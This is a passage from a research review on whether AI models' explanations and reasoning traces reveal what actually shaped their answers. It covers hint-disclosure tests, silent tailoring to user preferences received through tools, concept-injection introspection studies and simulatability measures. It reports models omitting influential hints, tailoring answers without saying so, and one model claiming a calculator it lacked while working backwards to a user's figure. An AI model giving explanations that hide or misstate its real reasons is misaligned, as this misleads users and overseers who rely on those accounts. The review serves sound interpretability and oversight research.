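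Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. Young calls the share of influenced answers whose reasoning relied on the hint "faithfulness", but "disclosure rate" is a more exact name, because the reasoning can disclose a hint and still misdescribe everything else that shaped the answer.

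The five kinds of written hint changed the answer in about a third of runs. The overall disclosure rate was 70 percent, but it varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
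| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning mentioned social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. The hiring user's remark "I'm leaning towards A" most resembles the professor's opinion, which the reasoning left out nearly half the time. It may mention helpful influences even less often. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 95 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so the rates in the table may overstate how often models disclose hints that point to right ones.

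A user who sees only the final answer is less likely to see the hint mentioned. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87 percent of the reasoning traces but only 29 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models may have left out the hint because they were asked only to select an option, not to explain their choice. Either way, an answer can omit a cause that the model had already written in its reasoning trace.

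### Have newer models become more open?

Disclosure rates rose from 25 and 39 percent in 2025 to between 40 and 90 percent in Young's results, but much of the rise may come from changes in the test. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39 to 75 percent. Young's experiment used more explicit hints, and its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The hosted model may also have been updated between the two experiments.

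Comparisons within Young's experiment are fairer. Explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, mentioned 90 percent of the hints that influenced its answers, compared with 75 percent for the older R1. In the Qwen family, the rate was 68 percent for the newer Qwen3.5-27B and 56 percent for the older QwQ-32B. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the averages hide low rates for some hints. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the grader hint 96 percent of the time but the professor's opinion only 24 percent. Model size explained almost none of the variation in rates between models.

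In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent open-weight models in August 2026, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They used questions with no single right answer, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was information about the user's leanings, given either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browser history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a chatbot receives search results or the contents of an inbox.

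Between 43 and 58 percent of the answers favored the user's side, depending on how the model received the cue. Gema and colleagues then looked for a statement in the trace that the model had decided to tailor its answer. This standard is stricter than looking for a mention of the cue, since a trace can mention that the user is conservative without stating that the model acted on it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They also recorded it less often when the preference came through a tool rather than a message, with a difference ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

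A model that rarely follows the cue has little to disclose, so the paper also reports how often, out of all eligible answers, a model followed the cue without recording the decision. If a model follows the cue in half of its answers and 40 percent of those traces don't record the decision, the rate is 20 percent. Every model did worse with tools on this measure too, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

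The researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. With this instruction, the difference in silent tailoring between cues from tools and cues in the user's message shrank for seven models and grew for four. For the three Qwen models, it shrank mostly because silent tailoring became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

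The evidence doesn't show that reasoning traces have steadily become more faithful. Traces from newer open-weight models often mention a blunt hint in the question, but they do so less when the influence is indirect, which is probably the more common situation for a chatbot with access to a user's files. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested the closed models that most people use. In Eftekharizadeh's result from the same year, explanations seldom mentioned a misleading hint, which suggests that findings depend heavily on the models and the set-up.

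### Why a trace is better evidence, and why it isn't a transcript

A trace can be part of what causes the answer, and researchers can test whether it is by altering the trace. They can't do this with an explanation written after the answer. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning substantially more in some tasks than in others. An inserted mistake that carries through to the answer shows that the model is using what it wrote, but if the mistake has no effect, the model may have reached its answer another way.

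But even a trace that the model uses is an incomplete record of the computation, because it doesn't include the activations that led the model to write one word rather than another. For example, a model might write "A's experience is decisive" and choose A because of that sentence, without mentioning that the order of the résumés led it to write about A's experience.

Anthropic's researchers found that the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out did not always match how it reached its answer. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its activations showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided, by 5. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. When the user mentioned having got 4, the model worked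 backwards. It divided 4 by 5, presented the resulting 0.8 as the cosine, and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the steps changed to match.

The steps of the false derivation are written in the same order as those of an honest one. The text did help produce the final 4, since the model multiplied the 0.8 it had written, but it hid where the 0.8 came from.

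So a trace is most informative when it contains something unflattering, such as "the user prefers A, so I'll go with A", which gives the user a specific reason to ask again without the stated preference. A trace that discusses only qualifications is much weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the answer. Gema and colleagues measured how much traces helped another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, spot tailored answers. With only the conversation and the answer, it ranked a tailored reply above an untailored one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the trace improved this by 1 or 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool.

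### Objections to the tests

Hidden-cue tests only work when the cue changes the model's answer. If newer models ignore a professor's mistaken opinion, researchers will have fewer changed answers to examine, and those may be unusual, such as answers to questions on which the model was already unsure. A high disclosure rate might then be weak evidence about ordinary answers. Some hints already change few answers. In Young's study, moving the wrong option to first place without adding any text changed only 186 answers across all 12 models.

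Young's hints still changed answers at average rates ranging from 20 percent for the most resistant model to 45 percent for the most susceptible. Questions of judgement, such as whom to hire, leave more room for influence than exam questions do because they have no correct answer. Some tests also don't need planted hints. Matton and colleagues changed ordinary details already in the question, and Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints.

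Herrewijnen and colleagues raise broader problems and conclude that existing methods based on altered inputs are unsuitable for self-explanations. The altered text may be unnatural. If a researcher blanks out half of a review, the model might refuse to answer or fall back on general knowledge, and neither reaction shows how it handled the original. Edits written by a model may contain patterns that other models respond to. Even a change in spacing or punctuation can alter an answer, so when an answer changes after an edit, the edit's meaning isn't necessarily the cause.

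This objection is strong against Randl and colleagues' method of hiding words, but much weaker against swapping "man" and "woman" in a question, which leaves the question ordinary. Gema and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using the same cue text in the user's message and the tool result. Artificial scenarios can still look like tests. In some conditions, 14 percent of Kimi K2.6's traces showed signs that it recognised a test, but excluding those traces barely changed the difference between messages and tools.

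Tests that alter one part of an input at a time can also miss a cause when another is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose A has both more experience and a better degree, and either would be enough to win. Removing the experience leaves the answer unchanged, so someone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that "because A has more experience" was false. These tests are more convincing when the answer does change.

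Variation between runs can also distort the results. If a model is evenly split between options C and D whatever the hint says, and the hint points to D, the model will answer C without the hint and D with it in a quarter of all pairs by chance. A test based on single runs counts each of these pairs as a case where the hint changed the answer. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, the test counts that as an omission, even though the hint had no effect. This would make models look less open than they are. Young set the randomness to zero, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Matton and colleagues dealt with it more directly by using 50 replies per question, as did Mayne and colleagues in 2025 by using 50 reworded prompts.

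Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can affect the answer. A model that must justify its choice might choose differently from one that only has to name a candidate, so results from one setup may not apply to the other.

The largest error may come from how explanations are judged. Young scored the same traces in a second way, accepting any that matched certain key phrases and sending the rest to a panel of three models. The overall disclosure rate rose from 70 to 83 percent, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 54 to 97 percent. It seems that nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half acknowledged relying on the professor's view, according to the stricter judge. Which figure matters depends on whether the reader wants an explanation to mention the cue or to admit that the cue affected the answer.

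Because of these difficulties, no percentage from these experiments can serve as the chance that a given chatbot has left something out of a given explanation. Some researchers, including Mayne, Kang and colleagues, prefer to measure how well explanations help an observer predict a model's answers. But the objections don't explain away the omissions. Across 200 runs, a preference followed the word "woman" from one applicant to the other, while the explanations never mentioned gender. Random variation and sensitivity to punctuation can't plausibly account for that. A generous or strict judge also doesn't account for a difference that appears in all 15 models when the same words reach the model by a different route. For the employer with two résumés, an explanation that doesn't mention names, order or the user's own opinion is therefore poor evidence that they played no part.

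## Can models report on their own internal states?

An explanation may leave out a cause because the model can't report it, or because it can but doesn't. Experiments that change the input can't distinguish these cases. Other researchers have therefore tested whether models can report on their own activations at all. They mostly use concept injection, which adds the representation of a chosen concept to the model's activations, so they know what the model should report.

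### What counts as introspection

Two of Lindsey's four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state are that it be accurate and grounded. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was inaccurate. A statement such as "I am a transformer" is not grounded if the model has only memorised it.

Lindsey's third criterion is internality: the state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, and the chatbot later says so based on its own strange replies in the conversation. The report is true, and it would have been different if the trick had failed, but it doesn't meet this criterion because anyone who read the conversation could have made it.

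The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then produces the last word. The answer is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model did not register the state as its own before producing the word.

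Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this last criterion directly. Instead, the experiments use questions that the injected word doesn't answer. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say that it has detected something unusual.

### Noticing an injected thought

In the main experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In one trial, the injected pattern represented text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and linked it to loudness or shouting. The claim came at the start of the reply, before the injection had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it.

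At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. So in this set-up, a "yes" was strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" did little to rule one out.

Even the successful replies may be partly made up. Opus 4.1 described the capital-letters injection as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify the detection and the concept, but not these details, which the wording of the question may have encouraged. In other trials, the model claimed to have an emotional response to the injection, which Lindsey could not check either.

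### A real signal with invented content

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its intelligible replies, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. For Llama, the ranges were 4 to 32 percent and 1 to 13 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, although there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

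Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those guesses were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, they should have made near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Instead, their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. Qwen seems to have been giving a default answer, since it also gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent when told to "Name a word", though only 2.4 percent when told to pick a random one.

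Lederman and Mahowald found two further signs that detecting an injection and naming it are separate processes. Before the question, the model normally acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." When the researchers replaced this with the name of the concept, such as "Bread.", correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In another test, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Correct naming dropped sharply, which suggests that many of the correct names had come from the injection making the model output the word, rather than from the model recognising the concept.

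A reply can therefore mix a grounded claim with an invented one, as in Lindsey's prefill experiment. In "I detect an injected thought, and it's about an apple," the first half is based on a real detection and the second is a guess, but both sound equally confident. A user who learned that the first half was reliable would have good reason to trust the whole reply and would be misled by the second half. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

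### Are the models just more inclined to say yes?

As with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results, the injections might just have pushed the models towards "yes". In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this push fully explains the "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection shifted both kinds of answer towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999.

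Yet the same model did well on tasks where a bias towards "yes" couldn't help it. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. The model picked the right one up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83 percent accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the first several layers.

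General agreeableness explains some, but not all, of larger models' claims to detect injected thoughts. At one setting that worked well for detection, Lederman and Mahowald's injections also led Qwen to claim 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

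*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives stronger evidence against a simple bias toward answering "yes", mainly from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. If the model detected injected patterns only because they pushed it in a single "yes" direction, reversing a pattern should reverse its effect. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions.

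The study also traced how detection happens. Some components in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress components in later layers that make the model answer "no" by default, which allows it to report a detection instead.

That default comes from training. Before it was trained as a chatbot, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo, began to tell the difference once developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. When the researchers disabled the part of Gemma's activations that drives refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 percent. This supports Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' suggestion that training teaches models to deny unusual abilities. A model may therefore deny that it can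 tell anything about its own state because of how it learned to talk about itself, rather than because it lacks the information.

### Noticing that something is odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even these results fall short of introspection. It requires a test of introspection to meet two conditions: privileged access and second-order computation.

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that is unavailable to an outsider who sees only its inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives hunger as the human example. People can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from what they say and do.

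Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that seemed to show this kind of access. In one, earlier researchers used a model's activations to measure how strongly it favored a fact learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and how strongly it favored a contradicting claim in the prompt. They sorted these measurements into three levels and showed the model some examples. Llama 3 70B then predicted its own level with 46 percent accuracy for the learned facts and 54 percent for the contradicting claims.

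Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do the same job. It received only the fixed lists of numbers that represent two names, such as "France" and "Rome", as they enter the model, without the rest of the prompt or any later activations. It scored 50 and 55 percent. The model's apparent self-knowledge was therefore no better than what an outsider could work out from the two names, perhaps from how common they are.

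Aoki and colleagues found a similar weakness in claims that models can *control* their activations. An earlier experiment had asked models to move their activations in a "moral" direction, which a model could do by writing a kinder sentence. Aoki and colleagues had four open-weight models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn gave them a score computed from their activations. Any control was small and inconsistent. In their main example, the activations drifted the same way whether the score rewarded that change, rewarded the opposite or was random. Lindsey did find that a model represents aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while writing an unrelated sentence, but that instruction named the concept.

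Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that it does not show what the model detected. In Lindsey's trials, "someone tampered with my activations" and "something is unusual" were always either both true or both false. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

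Singh and colleagues' other condition, second-order computation, resembles Lindsey's metacognitive representation. The model must form a representation *about* one of its representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Reliable reports don't prove that a model does this, because a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size and often be right, without monitoring itself beyond that check.

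A user who only wants a single accurate report does not need the model to represent its own internal state. People rely on smoke alarms, which have no representation of their own sensors. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, likewise do not treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection if the report is grounded and internal and does more than translate the disturbance into a word.

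The user does need a report that distinguishes between possible causes. If an alarm goes off for smoke, steam and dust, you can't tell from the sound which of them is in the room. A model that confuses odd prompts with injections fails in the same practical way, and this would matter to the user even if the model represented its own representations perfectly.

Second-order computation would still be worth having because a general ability to monitor internal states, unlike a special-purpose alarm, might work on questions that nobody has tested. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes this point with an imaginary training task in which a model learns to count the places where someone has duplicated its activations. The model would probably become very good at this, but there is no clear reason it would get better at reporting anything else about itself.

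### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Researchers can also test privileged access without touching the activations, by asking a second model the same question about the first. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), in which a Gemini model wrote a sentence and correctly judged from it whether its own temperature was high or low. That paper counts this as a modest form of introspection because the temperature influenced the report.

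Song and colleagues reply with the analogy of a feverish person whose temperature is taken while they sleep and who is shown the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report having a fever, and the fever caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which a model introspects only if its method of learning about its own state is more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

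In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judging their own sentences did no better than models judging another model's, and neither did better than guessing.

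*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found a similar failure with grammar, according to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). When models said whether a sentence was grammatical, their answers matched their own probabilities for that sentence no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence on privileged access "mixed". The main evidence that models have such access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024).

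Binder and colleagues asked models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. One question asked for the second character of the model's response to "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number about Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time.

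GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2 percent as training examples were added, so its shortfall wasn't just due to too little training. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's own behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. The researchers suggest that a model simulates itself, working out internally what it would say and then identifying the property it was asked about.

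If models could predict their own behavior for any prompt, they could check their own explanations, for example by simulating the choice with the résumés in the other order, but their ability is narrow. Without special training, the models did little better than always giving the most common answer. Even with training, they failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as whether a film review they would write would be positive. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models misjudge which edits would change their own predictions, which also suggests that untrained models can't simulate themselves well.

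The result most relevant to the hiring case comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would sway their answers. Llama predicted its own susceptibility with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained only on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 76.5 percent. Both were well above the 50 percent baseline, so this kind of influence is fairly predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it. When a user says "I'm leaning towards A", the chatbot may have no inside information about whether the remark will sway it.

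### How a report forms inside the model

Several studies from autumn 2026 examined the mechanisms behind these reports. Zou and colleagues gave three small open-weight models a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The models had to name the position or answer "none", and the researchers read the answer from the probabilities for the first word of the reply. Average accuracies ranged from 44 to 66 percent, against 10 percent for guessing, on concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The models couldn't locate random patterns of the same size, so they weren't responding to just any disturbance. The models were also less cautious than Claude. On trials without an injection, Llama wrongly named a position 37 percent of the time.

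Each layer has many attention heads, which compare queries with keys in parallel. Zou and colleagues found about 32 "gate" heads in each model that influence whether it reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that help determine which position it gives. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often. When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different word, that word's position became the most common answer. This is unusually direct evidence that a report depends on the state it describes. It also shows that separate mechanisms can determine whether a model reports something and what it reports, as Lederman and Mahowald's results implied.

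A model's ability to locate an injection may not be very impressive, since a simple classifier that reads the model's activations can do it more accurately. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared such a classifier with OLMo 3 32B on sets of nine sentences, one of which the researchers had altered. The classifier found the altered sentence 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. Early in training, the classifier already scored 98.3 percent while the model was still guessing. In an untrained network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2 percent, more than three times the chance rate.

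An injection therefore leaves a trace that is very easy to find, and a model that reports it may not have inspected anything deep. The results also depended heavily on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent.

A strong internal state can also go unreported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states that its author labels "pain". The states changed the models' behaviour, and a classifier could still detect them at the point where the answer formed. The models could learn to name the state without error, but without that training, none of the ways of asking produced more reports than matched control conditions did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. This is closer to the problem with explanations than most injection experiments are, since the models didn't mention a state that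 influenced what they did.

### The small part of a computation that a model can talk about

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, proposes an explanation for why a model could report some of its internal states and not others. It borrows an idea from neuroscience, that a brain does most of its processing in specialised systems and shares only a small selection of the results widely enough for a person to talk about them. The researchers looked for a similar division in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

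Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the activation patterns that make a model likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Let *h* be the activations on one token at some layer, and *h′* the activations at the last layer, on the same token or a later one. The derivative ∂*h′*/∂*h* describes how a small change in *h* would alter *h′*. The researchers average this derivative over many tokens in 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging picks out patterns the model is ready to put into words in general, not only in one particular sentence.

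At any moment, around 25 of these word patterns are active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part the J-space.

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model said it had thought of rugby. They then took a fuller representation of each concept, of the kind used in Lindsey's injections, and split it into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in only 5 percent of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the change from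 spreading into the J-space.

A model can therefore report some of its internal content, which qualifies the "apple" result. In a version of the injected-thought experiment, the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's reply, claiming that it had detected a thought. Without an injection, the model would have continued with "elephant". When they injected a J-space pattern into the user's message, it named the injected concept in most trials. But this shows only that Sonnet could name a concept after the researchers had put it in the right format and had already written that Sonnet detected a thought.

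The next experiments matter more for explanations because they compare what a model says with what it does. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, even when the name didn't affect what the model wrote.

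In another test, Sonnet continued a text with a fixed line width and broke its lines in about the right place. It must have been using the width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model had information about the width in a form it could use and, when asked, also in a form it could report.

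Other tasks do depend on the J-space. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet has to identify the animal as a spider, which the text doesn't mention. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6, and swaps like this worked on 70 percent of 50 such questions. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space patterns, accuracy on these questions fell to almost nothing at the strongest setting. Accuracy barely fell on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. It fell much less on maths problems when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

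The lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, and the researchers expect it to miss part of what the model can report. For example, the model might have a pattern meaning "the order of the résumés swayed me" that the lens can't show.

### What this implies for "why did you choose A?"

These researchers asked models whether a state was present, where it was or what it was about. None asked a model why it had chosen one candidate over another. A state can be present without affecting the output. While Sonnet was continuing the Spanish passage, for example, the word "Spanish" was in the J-space but had no effect on the text. In the same way, "experience" could be there for the chatbot to report while the order of the résumés determined its choice through a separate process. The chatbot would then give the wrong reason for choosing A, even though it accurately reported what it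 had in mind.

Some choices probably do pass through the part of its processing that a model can report. In one of the workspace experiments, Sonnet had to choose A or B after learning that its previous choice, A, had made it happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens, and swapping one for the other flipped the choice. If the hiring chatbot reaches a conclusion about each candidate and then combines those conclusions, it might likewise be able to report its main reason. But it could also compare the résumés using the kind of quick judgement that still works without the J-space, and the user can't tell from the answer "A" which it did.

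The order of the résumés is a particularly hard cause to report, because the chatbot would need information about the effect of A coming first, and none of these experiments tested whether models have such information. The experiments cover the user's stated preference a little better, because Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict being swayed, and found no inside knowledge.

Denials deserve the least trust, such as a chatbot answering "no" when a user asks, "Did my preference for A influence you?" In the injection experiments, models answered "no" by default, including after most injections, and disabling refusals turned many of those answers into correct detections. An admission isn't proof either, since the chatbot might agree that the preference swayed it simply because the question suggested it. The low rate of false alarms applies to a question about injected thoughts,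 not to one about the user's preference.

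## Do self-explanations help predict what the model will do?

A user who asks "why?" may care more about what the chatbot will do next than about its activations. Suppose the employer plans to use the chatbot on another hundred pairs of résumés. "Because A has more experience" would be a useful explanation if the chatbot went on to favour experience, however it produced its first answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, and the results are the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations.

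In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues had people read a model's explanation of one answer and guess how it would answer other questions. Even the best models of the time wrote explanations that misled readers about their behavior, and more plausible explanations didn't make the guesses more accurate. But the researchers measured accuracy only when people had the explanations, so they couldn't tell how well people would have guessed without them.

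### Measuring the gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares how well readers predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation shows what a model's decisions depend on, so it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, the reader should expect a different answer for an otherwise identical younger man. The researchers also wanted a test that would still work once planted hints no longer changed models' answers.

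They assembled 7,000 pairs of similar questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets consist of records about people, from which the model has to predict whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer will return, whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether an employee will leave, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill. Every question has two possible answers.

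In the six sets of records, the two questions in a pair differ in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure, and both come from the existing data. The researchers avoided inventing cases because edited records can be impossible. When they tried Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

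Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers. Five predictor models, four of them among the 18, then predicted how each model would answer the second question in a pair, once given only its answer to the first question and once given its explanation as well.

The simulatability gain is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. A gain of nine points means more when the predictors were already doing well, so the researchers divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

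normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, which is a score of 30 percent. A score of 100 percent means the predictors guessed every answer correctly with the explanations, zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions less accurate.

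The division can change how the models rank. Explanations from Gemini 3 Pro raised accuracy by 8.1 points, and those from Gemini 3 Flash raised it by 7.8. But Flash scores higher, at 30.8 percent against 28.4 percent for Pro, because it was more predictable to begin with and its gain is therefore divided by a smaller number.

### Where explanations helped and where they misled

Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average. The scores ranged from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a score of 34.7 percent. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the closed models. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer improved their scores little or not at all.

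Reasoning traces were less useful than explanations written for the user in predicting what a model would do. Mayne and colleagues compared the two in the Qwen models because their full traces are available. The relevant reason may have been harder to find in the traces, which averaged 722 words, than in the explanations, which averaged 135. Traces may still be better evidence of what caused an answer.

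The models also rated their confidence in each answer. These ratings were almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, but in the closed models, explanations improved predictions more when confidence was higher. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by 16.8 points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The small open-weight models showed no consistent pattern.

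Scores depended more on the subject of the questions than on the model. The average across all 18 models was 42.8 percent on diabetes cases and 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictions significantly worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent. The researchers also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, similar to the bake-sale question. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4 percent and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9 percent. Choosing between two job applicants partly resembles both kinds of task, so the high scores on medical records may not carry over to it.

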